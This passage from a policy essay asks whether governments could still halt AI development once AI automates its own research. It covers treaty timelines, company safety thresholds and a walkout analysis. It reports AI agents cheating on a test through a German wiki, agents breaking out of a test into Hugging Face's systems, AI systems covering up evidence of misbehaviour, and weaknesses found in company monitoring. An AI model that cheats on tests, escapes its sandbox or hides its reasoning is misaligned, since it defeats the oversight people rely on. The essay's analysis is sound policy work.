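| INF Treaty, first talks to first inspections | 6.6 years | 9.2 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, working group to entry into force | 17 years | 24 years | 34 years | 170 years |

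At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, two years of progress is about the gap between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5. If the pace doubled, developers would gain twice as many points during the talks.

Faster progress would also make a treaty's terms outdated while they are still being negotiated. Suppose negotiators agree early on a ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations when talks open would fall below the limit after 4.2 years, as in the earlier example. If methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as that, as Cotra's reasoning implies for a doubled overall pace, it would fall below the limit in 1.4 to 1.7 years, before the treaty is ready to sign. Eth and Davidson therefore expect that compute limits will need to be supported by direct monitoring of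 companies' research and internal models.

The right-hand column of the table is probably too pessimistic. If progress ran ten times faster, a threefold annual gain in methods would compound to about 3.5 billion-fold in two years, and developers would probably reach some limit before then. Verification also didn't take up most of the time in those precedents. The INF talks collapsed in 1983 and resumed in 1985 for political reasons, and inspections began less than seven months after the two leaders signed. Governments frightened of AI might agree quickly but still have to wait for equipment, since chips that can enforce the rules against a determined state could take years to develop and install.

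Fear alone doesn't make a company stop developing AI. On September 12, during METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was then developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

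Governments could instead stop first and negotiate afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear tests in late 1958, while their diplomats worked on a ban in Geneva. The pause held for almost three years without an agreed system of inspection, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in the meantime. A similar pause in AI development would prevent further advances during the talks, at least by those who kept to it. But while the nuclear powers could detect each other's large explosions from thousands of miles away, governments would have no equally good way to detect that a rival's AI systems had resumed research.

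## Why automated research is harder to observe

Outsiders learn about AI research mostly from the people doing it, who publish papers, change jobs, gossip with friends and occasionally talk to journalists. Automation would leave fewer of these people, and those who remained would know less about the work.

The loss would differ for a company's own staff, its home government, and a rival government.

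| Observer | What they can see now | What automation takes away | What they could still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Colleagues' code, experiments and results; office talk; unreleased models | First-hand knowledge of work that agents do; colleagues who might spot a problem | Logs, spending and the performance of internal models |
| The company's government | Released models, papers, hiring, whistleblowers, whatever the company reports | Potential whistleblowers; hiring as a sign of effort; released models as a guide to internal ones | Chip purchases, power use and anything the law lets it demand |
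| A rival government | The same public signs, plus satellite images and spies | Researchers it could recruit, or notice disappearing from public life | Large data centres, chip supply and stolen files |

Rivals can infer that secret research is under way when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A foreign intelligence service could draw a similar conclusion today if dozens of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing. But copies of a model have no publication record, so using them for secret research would not create a similar gap.

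Some of the secrecy began before much AI research was automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining.

### What the CSET workshop found

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research with people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that one was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

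The report describes how such an explosion could surprise governments. Research could accelerate enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside them. The public depends almost entirely on companies for information about automation, and Toner and colleagues call the information they release "patchy".

They also found that more data might not settle the argument. Someone who expects rapid progress can dismiss an apparent bottleneck as a temporary fault in the software tools, while someone who expects a plateau can reply that AI has so far automated only tasks that are easy to specify and check. A government with full access to a company could therefore see that agents were doing most of the work and still not know whether progress was about to speed up.

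### Fewer people who know

Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 99%. With 50 people it is 39%, and with five it is 5%. The 1% is invented, and people in a small team don't make up their minds independently. But a project that needs only a handful of people is much easier to hide.

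It also becomes harder to tell from hiring whether AI is replacing researchers. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing researchers. Toner and colleagues add that companies could sideline their researchers well before dismissing any of them.

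### Research that resembles ordinary use

Automated researchers are many copies of a model reading, reasoning and writing code, and a coding assistant does the same for paying customers. A company could move 10,000 H100s from customers to research without its data centre looking any different from outside. At a site with 300,000 chips, that would be about 3% of the total. By the earlier estimate, those 10,000 chips might do the thinking of about 3,200 researchers, and a company that hired that many people in a month would be in the news.

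This hides the search for better methods more effectively than it hides their use. To build a much more capable successor, the company would probably still need a large training run, which inspectors have a better chance of recognising.

### A longer wait before release

If a company uses a new model for its own research for three months before releasing it, outsiders who judge progress by public models are three months behind. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the same delay means they miss as much progress as used to take six months. At ten times the old pace, they miss as much as used to take two and a half years.

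The delay could also grow. Toner and colleagues point out that a company whose lead depends on automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. They expect this to widen the gap between the best models and those anyone can download, so downloadable models would also become a worse guide to the frontier.

Regulation that begins when a company releases a model would miss all of this. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them just before release doesn't adequately manage the risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) adds that recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies hadn't released.

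### More output than people can read

Even a company's own staff could lose track of the research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much they would have to read:

1. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, together they produce 10<sup>7</sup> tokens a second, or about 10<sup>12</sup> a day.
2. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> words a week, or about 10<sup>8</sup> a day.
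3. The agents therefore produce about 10,000 times as much as a thousand people can read.

It would take about ten million full-time readers to keep up. A thousand tokens a second is fast for one agent, but the total doesn't depend on each agent's speed. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would also produce 10<sup>7</sup> tokens a second, spread over 750,000 slower copies. Lermen calculates that the ratio will rise from 10,000 to about a million within four years if the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity.

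The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody supervises people by reading their every thought. The head of a human laboratory reads results and looks closely at a few of them. Spot checks like these would still catch common problems in automated research. If 1% of the agents' experiments had a particular flaw, a check of 300 random experiments would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, however many experiments there were. But if an agent had sabotaged one experiment in a million, the same check would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. So the volume of experiments seems a bigger obstacle to catching rare misconduct than to judging how fast research is going.

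Lermen expects companies to rely on other AI systems to summarise the work. Those systems would have to condense it by a factor of nearly 10,000 before anyone saw it, and people would have to trust that they had left out nothing important. People also tend to stop checking a process that usually works.

Some staff say this is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while the number of human review comments per line had fallen. Comments were far rarer still on code from automated accounts. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, since better code needs fewer corrections, but the trend is worrying alongside what staff report.

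One proposed remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain its design and results without help from AI. They wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they couldn't explain the design and results, they would have to stop work on the research until they understood it. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything.

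Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes understanding a condition for continuing development. Audits like these would keep staff useful as observers, but they would also limit research to a pace that people could follow. A company in a race would have a strong reason to refuse the audits unless its rivals had to accept them too.

### How outsiders learned about the agents on a German wiki

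For about two months in 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Thousands of agents traded answers to a timed test there, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). NDTV reports that the activity stopped on June 22. On September 4, 74 days later, four independent researchers who had been looking for unauthorised AI behaviour published a catalogue of nearly 18,000 posts.

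That weekend, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with a more serious one. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

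OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach the next day. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained the difference by saying that it treated the breach as a security incident but saw the wiki as another example of misaligned behaviour it had already documented in its research. The explanation is coherent, but OpenAI itself decided which category an incident belonged in, and so whether outsiders heard about it promptly.

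After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer their questions, according to Fortune (2026). Axios found that within days of the wiki report, volunteers were discovering other sites where agents had gathered.

These agents were cheating on a test rather than doing AI research, and the delay inside OpenAI was apparently only weeks. But outsiders found the agents only by looking at a public website. If the agents had spent those two months improving training methods on OpenAI's own servers, outsiders would have had no posts to find.

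### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Half of them are especially relevant to someone deciding whether to call a halt:

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How compute is divided between training, experiments, internal inference and customers | Agents taking over research, if internal inference grows faster than customers' use | More efficient models do the same work with less compute |
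| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Money moving from people to machines | Chip prices or larger training runs can also raise it |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing agents | Software can't record mental effort or thinking away from the screen |
| Lists of what agents may do without approval | The removal of human checkpoints, for example before a training run | Approval may be a formality |
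| Tests in which an agent tries to sabotage research | Whether the company's monitoring would catch it | They don't show whether an agent would try this unprompted |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Errors that get past reviewers | Nobody can count the defects that nobody finds |
| The yearly fall in compute needed for a given result | Faster algorithmic progress | It doesn't show whether AI caused the change |

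The metrics are most useful together. If compute shifted to internal inference, researchers stopped writing code, and agents gained permission to launch training runs, a change in chip prices would be unlikely to explain all three.

Companies have begun to publish some of this, such as OpenAI's figure for the growth of its internal coding inference. Outsiders have also tested companies' monitoring. METR lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and another at OpenAI, published in October, which a METR employee carried out with someone from the research organisation Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities in the systems meant to monitor the companies' agents.

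Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important step. Automating the last 5% of the work could speed up research enormously but would barely change a chart of how much of the work AI does.

Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations check the figures and that governments receive sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also conceal one company pulling far ahead of the rest.

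### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

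A company can comply without revealing how much of its research AI does or how fast its methods are improving. Toner and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did much to make such information public. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but it may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

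SB 53 also protects frontier developers' employees who report certain dangers. Most older whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and automating research very quickly isn't illegal. The protection is more useful while developers still have many employees who could report a danger.

Stricter disclosure duties could discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. Some people at the CSET workshop who had worked in government said companies were fairly willing to share information informally. If the law specified what companies had to disclose, their lawyers might stop them from saying anything more. The refusal Ryan described suggests that governments shouldn't rely too heavily on goodwill, though a question from two members of Congress differs from a private conversation with an agency the company trusts.

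### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies could also let outsiders observe them from the inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

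On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

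METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research, along with its assessment of how much the company's progress had sped up. METR's access has already helped correct Anthropic's public account of its speed-up, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders describe how their agents might misbehave than how quickly their research is advancing, but a government considering a halt would most need to know the pace of research.

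In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

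The point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can hire more people, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and the publication terms give it some independence. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. Amodei seems to accept that a voluntary commitment isn't enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that legislation should require embedded evaluators.

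Even a legal requirement would do little to reassure a rival government. China would have no particular reason to believe an American non-profit's account of an American company, especially an account with the crucial pages missing.

### Why some research could become easier to watch

Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents' research can be easier to audit than people's because agents leave extensive logs, including written reasoning. Agents do their research on computers, while people do much of theirs in conversation or in their heads. Companies can also monitor agents continuously. Human researchers would object to having every minute recorded.

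The logs would be cheap to store. A token is about four characters of text, so Lermen's 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day would take up about four terabytes, four times the size of a leading open model's weights. No person could read them all, but other AI systems could search them. An inspector could then find out when agents first tested a particular training method, a level of detail that few governments have ever had about anyone's research.

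The logs are only as useful as they are complete and accurate. Lermen notes that models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and that some researchers are developing models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words. An automated researcher might adopt such a method for efficiency. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. A company or state that wanted to hide its research could also withhold the logs or hand over edited ones.

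Physical evidence, such as a large data centre's power lines, is harder to alter than records. Automation could make this evidence more informative, because a state would need chips and power to add automated researchers as well as to train models. A rival that could no longer count researchers could still estimate the maximum number of automated ones a site could support.

That would give only an upper limit. The same building could be serving millions of customers, and neither a satellite image nor an electricity bill would show how many of its chips had been moved to research. To find that out, a rival would need inspectors inside the data centre or a source inside the company.

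## What level of automation would count

An inspector inside the company would still need to know what to look for. Companies, forecasters and academics have proposed many thresholds for automated AI research. The weakest is based on how much code AI writes, and the strongest requires a model to build its successor with no human work. Most track risk or progress inside a company rather than whether anyone could still halt AI development.

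One question relates any of them to a halt: if every human researcher stopped work tomorrow, how much progress would continue?

### Code and tasks

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest threshold to measure. A company counts how many of the changes accepted into its main codebase were written by a model. In May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share at 80%, as Salvaggio notes.

But a high share is weak evidence that AI could continue alone. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that people still decided which parts of the code AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers had to check the results line by line. If those people stopped work, the agents would finish their current assignments and then have nothing to do.

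A company could instead measure the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided. It would give agents a sample of real tasks, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and count the ones the agents finished without help. That share depends heavily on the length of the tasks. If an agent can only manage two-hour tasks, someone has to break longer projects into two-hour pieces.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, proposes a halt once the horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. People would probably still be choosing the projects at that point, so progress would stop if they all left, though not immediately. Agents with long assignments could keep working for a while, and any training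 run already under way would probably finish.

Toner and colleagues warn that tests underrepresent "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or have no clear measure of success. They suggest two measures that seem closer to showing who is really doing the research. One is the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. The other compares the compute used for experiments that AI mostly designed with that used for experiments people designed.

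OpenAI defines its public goals by the tasks a system can do. Its "automated research intern" is "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", according to Fortune (2026). Such a system would stop in a walkout because nobody would be directing it. OpenAI's next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less human input. OpenAI also reported using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. By that count, agents supplied about three-quarters of the working time, but the count doesn't measure results.

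### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The three leading American developers each set thresholds for AI research in their safety policies. The wording below comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind. OpenAI's thresholds may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

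| Threshold | Definition | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's effect equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard of security |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Tighten security, and make a safety case before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways |
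| Anthropic, pace | The company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause | Log all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that outsiders review |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard |
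| Anthropic, replacement | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost | The same as for its pace threshold |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | The same as for acceleration, with stricter security |

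Only OpenAI promises to stop development, and only until it has worked out what protections it needs. Google requires its safety case before deployment but not before further development. These policies specify when a company should protect its models better, but not when a government is about to lose the ability to intervene.

### Thresholds based on speed

Anthropic's doubled rate means two ordinary years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute triples in an ordinary year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A doubled rate would therefore mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

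The comparison also has to hold against the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models, so that one lucky release can't trigger the threshold. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling its researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower bar, since twice as much labour doesn't normally produce twice as much progress.

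By Amdahl's law, research can go three times as fast only if AI has taken over at least two-thirds of the work. The required share is probably higher, because researchers also wait for experiments. People could still be doing the rest of the work, and progress could stop without them.

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a higher bar. Its example is making an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. In principle, AI could produce that speed-up after taking over only 80% of the work. OpenAI treats the speed-up as a sign of "fully automated AI R&D". The company could therefore cross its highest threshold while people still did a fifth of the work and could still stop it.

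OpenAI might also recognise the speed-up late. If "several months" means four, the company would have built about four new generations of models before it could confirm that the pace had lasted. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or explained how to compare one release with another, and that the company would judge the result itself. It also calls a fivefold speed-up too permissive compared with Anthropic's twofold one. The lower figure does seem better as a warning for a halt, because it leaves more time.

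Google gives no figure for its acceleration level. It may use its own record of speeding up AI research as evidence, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than Google does.

Every speed threshold would miss slow research that needs no people. Suppose a system could do all of AI research at a tenth of a human laboratory's pace. It wouldn't speed research up, so it wouldn't meet any of these thresholds, but its work would continue after every researcher had left.

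### Replacing coders, then researchers

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by whose jobs AI could do. An automated coder could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. A superhuman AI researcher could also automate the rest of AI R&D, so the project would no longer need human researchers. Beyond that is a superintelligent AI researcher, which would be far better than the best human researchers.

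The ability to control AI development through the people who do it would change most in the step from an automated coder to an automated researcher. An automated coder can build any experiment someone describes, but people still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If those people stopped working, the coder would finish the experiments already on its list and progress would soon stop.

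Toner and colleagues divide the same ground into a ladder of four rungs:

1. Software and hardware engineering, such as debugging code and managing clusters of chips
2. Conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing data
3. Ideation, which means proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them
4. Strategy and leadership, such as setting priorities for a whole research programme

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for the first rung, a few for the second and none for the upper two. Realistic tests of the upper rungs would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which are mostly secret. AI might therefore show little measurable progress on the upper rungs until shortly before it could do everything. As a partial substitute for benchmarks, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next.

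Anthropic's replacement threshold covers the work on all four rungs, or at least the part that its research scientists and engineers do. If Anthropic could replace those employees, its research would continue after they left.

Anthropic's threshold includes a cost limit, which makes sense for a company but is less useful for judging whether a halt is still possible. Suppose 1,000 researchers cost $1 billion a year, or $1 million each. A system that replaced them for $20 billion would cost four times Anthropic's limit, and no company would choose it over people. But a major power might accept that cost if it wanted a secret programme and couldn't recruit 1,000 trustworthy experts. The need to recruit researchers would then stop constraining that government before Anthropic's threshold was met.

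Google's version has a different problem, because the word "any" is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, Google could cross the threshold while still depending on people in every other team. If it means whichever team is chosen, the model must be able to do every team's work, though perhaps not all at once. A model might be able to replace each team individually by relying on the judgement of people in the other teams, but fail if all the teams left together.

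OpenAI's term "superhuman research-scientist agent" suggests a system better than the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. Such an agent could probably run the research alone if other AI systems handled the engineering. OpenAI hasn't said how it would establish that an agent is superhuman.

### A model that builds its successor

The highest threshold is full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor with no human work. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there aren't yet clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

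Some authors use a looser standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for systems that do much of the work of generating, testing and adopting improvements with limited human direction. This definition could still apply when the improvement would stop if certain people left. The paper addresses this by requiring anyone who uses the term to specify how much people are involved and where. It also notes that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show that each round of improvements makes the next one possible.

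On October 30, 2026, Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported on a roadmap that 35 Chinese researchers had published in September as *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It has five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
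3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI also decides how the model adapts after deployment.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this scale and put 5.9% of them, or about 29, at Level 5. But achieving lasting gains from one generation of models to the next remains an open problem, so a system can be free to redesign how it improves itself and still not get much better.

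Even at Level 5, the roadmap allows people to set objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. If those people left, whether development continued would depend on the default. If each new model goes ahead unless somebody objects, development would continue. If each new model needs a signature, or the system needs someone to grant it more chips, development would stop until somebody changed the rule. An inspector could find out which default applied by reading the company's procedures, without predicting anything about the model.

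### If every researcher stopped work tomorrow

The effect of a walkout depends on how much of the work AI does and on how well it could do the rest. The table sets the pace of research before automation at 1. It assumes that AI does its share instantly, that chips never slow the work, and that the remaining tasks go faster in proportion to the number of people doing them.

| Share of the original work that AI does | Everyone stays | Everyone leaves, and nobody can skip the remaining steps | Everyone leaves, and AI does the remaining steps at a twentieth of their pace | Nine in ten researchers leave |
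|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | As fast as compute allows | No change | No change | No change |

At 80% automation, research could progress five times faster and still stop once the agents had finished their assignments. A government that saw the speed-up might conclude that it had already lost control, even though the research could not continue without people.

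People who do the remaining steps can slow the research by leaving only if nobody can skip those steps. Choosing the next experiment is hard to skip, because the agents need something to work on. Reviewing code is much easier to skip, though more mistakes would get through. If people at a laboratory mostly check the agents' work, their departure would make the research less reliable but might not slow it. A company in a race, or a state running a secret project, would be tempted to accept less reliable research.

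AI might also be able to do the remaining steps badly. Companies keep people in a job when they do it better than a model, even if the model could do it too. At 95% automation, even if AI did the last 5% at a twentieth of the human pace, research would continue as fast as it did before automation. So people could lose the ability to stop the work while the company still employed them, paid them well and called them essential.

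A partial walkout loses its effect sooner than a complete one. If nine in ten researchers had left before automation, research would have slowed to a tenth of its pace. At 95% automation, the remaining tenth could continue research at twice the old pace. If only a quarter of the researchers left, the pace would fall from 20 times the old pace to 15 times. That would be a serious loss for a company in a race, but research would be far from halted.

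At 100% automation, AI research continues no matter which researchers leave. Its pace then depends on compute, and a government that wants to stop it has to work through the people who control the chips.

A company could try a small version of this experiment by giving one research team two weeks off and seeing what its agents achieved. The result would be more informative than counting lines of code, but it would miss problems that take longer than two weeks to appear, and leaving capable agents unsupervised would itself be risky.

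### Why the last people could matter more

If a company with 1,000 researchers reached 95% automation, it could keep them all and work up to 20 times faster. But if a chip shortage prevented it from using that much labour, it might keep only 50 of them and continue at the old pace. Losing those 50 would then stop the research completely, as long as AI couldn't do their work, whereas losing 50 researchers before automation would have slowed it by 5%.

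Those 50 researchers would be a stronger point of control than the original 1,000. A government would have far fewer people to find, interview and protect if they reported something. The researchers could also more easily agree on conditions and act together, which 1,000 people rarely manage. And if their skill was research taste, the company couldn't replace them with ordinary engineers.

It could rehire the other 950, though, unless the halt also covered them or their skills had gone out of date. The change also helps governments dealing with companies that operate openly, but it makes a hidden state programme harder to detect, because such a programme would need fewer recruits too.

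The advantage would also be temporary. Each job that AI learned would leave fewer people and make each of them harder to do without, until AI learned the last job and people had no control over the work. Control through people could therefore be strongest shortly before it disappeared. A government might see the company's dependence on a few people and wrongly conclude that there was plenty of time to act.

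### Which claim becomes true at which level

The argument that automated research makes a halt impossible depends on four claims, which may become true at different levels of automation. The table is an original analysis that combines the walkout test with the company thresholds, and its levels are judgements rather than measurements.

| Claim | Level at which it could become true | Closest published threshold |
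|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes harder to see | No particular level. It can begin once a company uses unreleased models for its own research, and it gets worse as fewer people know about the work | None of the company thresholds. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between internal and public models |
| Progress speeds up | Gradually, with a speed-up of at most 2 times at 50% automation, 5 times at 80% and 20 times at 95% | Anthropic's doubled pace, followed by OpenAI's fivefold speed-up |
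| Compute becomes the only point of control, including chips that only run models | Inference starts to matter when a copied model can find useful methods with little expert help, probably somewhere between automated coding and matching the best researchers. Compute becomes the *only* control at about 100% | Google's automation level |
| People stop being a point of control | Partial walkouts fail at about 90%, when the last tenth of the staff can keep up the old pace. Complete ones fail at 100%, or earlier if AI can do the remaining steps passably | Anthropic's replacement of all its research staff, without the limit on cost |

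The row on compute is the least certain. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so anyone who stole only the weights would get less of the benefit. At its automation level, Google warns that someone with enough compute could quickly build much more powerful systems. This suggests that governments could still concentrate on training while AI only speeds people up, but would need to watch inference closely by the time AI can replace them.

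The order affects the choice of marker. If governments chose a doubled pace, they would act while people could probably still stop the work, but possibly after outsiders could no longer see much of it. If they waited until AI could replace every researcher, they could no longer control the work through people and would depend on inspecting chips. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress therefore doesn't mean that its researchers could no longer stop its work.

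### Whether there is a line at all

One objection to all of this is that AI takes over research gradually, and nothing special happens between 94% and 95% automation. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected people to stay central indefinitely, because further progress would keep requiring new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do. AI might then do 95% of the tasks that researchers had in 2024 without ever coming close to doing all the tasks they have at any given time.

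A single percentage also hides differences between the stages of model development. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, grades each stage separately. For operators, the basic routines that chips run, AI at Level 2 works from established templates. At Level 4, it designs, tests and repairs the routines by itself once people have set the targets. In between, people must approve any consequential change that is specific to the hardware. A company could be at Level 4 for operators and Level 2 for the software that manages training, and an average of the two would not predict what would happen if its staff left.

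The objection is right that control through people needn't disappear suddenly. The sharp drop between 95% and 100% automation comes from assuming that AI can't do the last tasks at all. If AI can do them slowly and gets a little better each month, a complete walkout gradually loses its effect.

Governments often draw lines across a continuum. Nuclear inspectors classify uranium as highly enriched from 20%, although weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. The 20% line doesn't mark a physical change, but a state that has reached it has already done about nine-tenths of the work of getting to 90%. The line is useful because it comes early and inspectors can measure it. A line for AI research could also come early, but measuring it would be harder because no instrument measures research taste and the company being measured holds most of the evidence.

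Regulators could also set several thresholds, with different rules at each. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), proposes leaving ordinary assistance alone, requiring a special permit once AI does most of the research, and banning unsupervised development of full self-improvement. Any single threshold would then matter less, although regulators would still have to decide whether a company had crossed it.

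Barnett sees the unclear line as a reason for governments to act early, before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. He argues that they can relax rules imposed too soon but may be unable to recover what they lose by acting too late.

This answers the objection that a blurred line is useless, but it doesn't settle how early to act. The same reasoning would have supported a halt in 2020, when there was far less reason for one. A halt several years too soon would deprive people of whatever the missing models would have done for medicine or science. Barnett's case is more convincing for the preparations he recommends, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report on automation. He expects these to cost relatively little, and they would be worth having wherever the line is.

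## How far AI research was automated by the end of 2026

If every researcher at the leading AI companies had stopped work in December 2026, progress would probably have slowed sharply once the AI agents finished their assigned tasks. AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and completing nearly half of the shorter research tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave it, but people still set the research priorities. Most of the evidence comes from those two companies' own measurements. It is much stronger for coding than for judgement, and judgement matters more to whether a halt could work by having people stop.

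### Writing code

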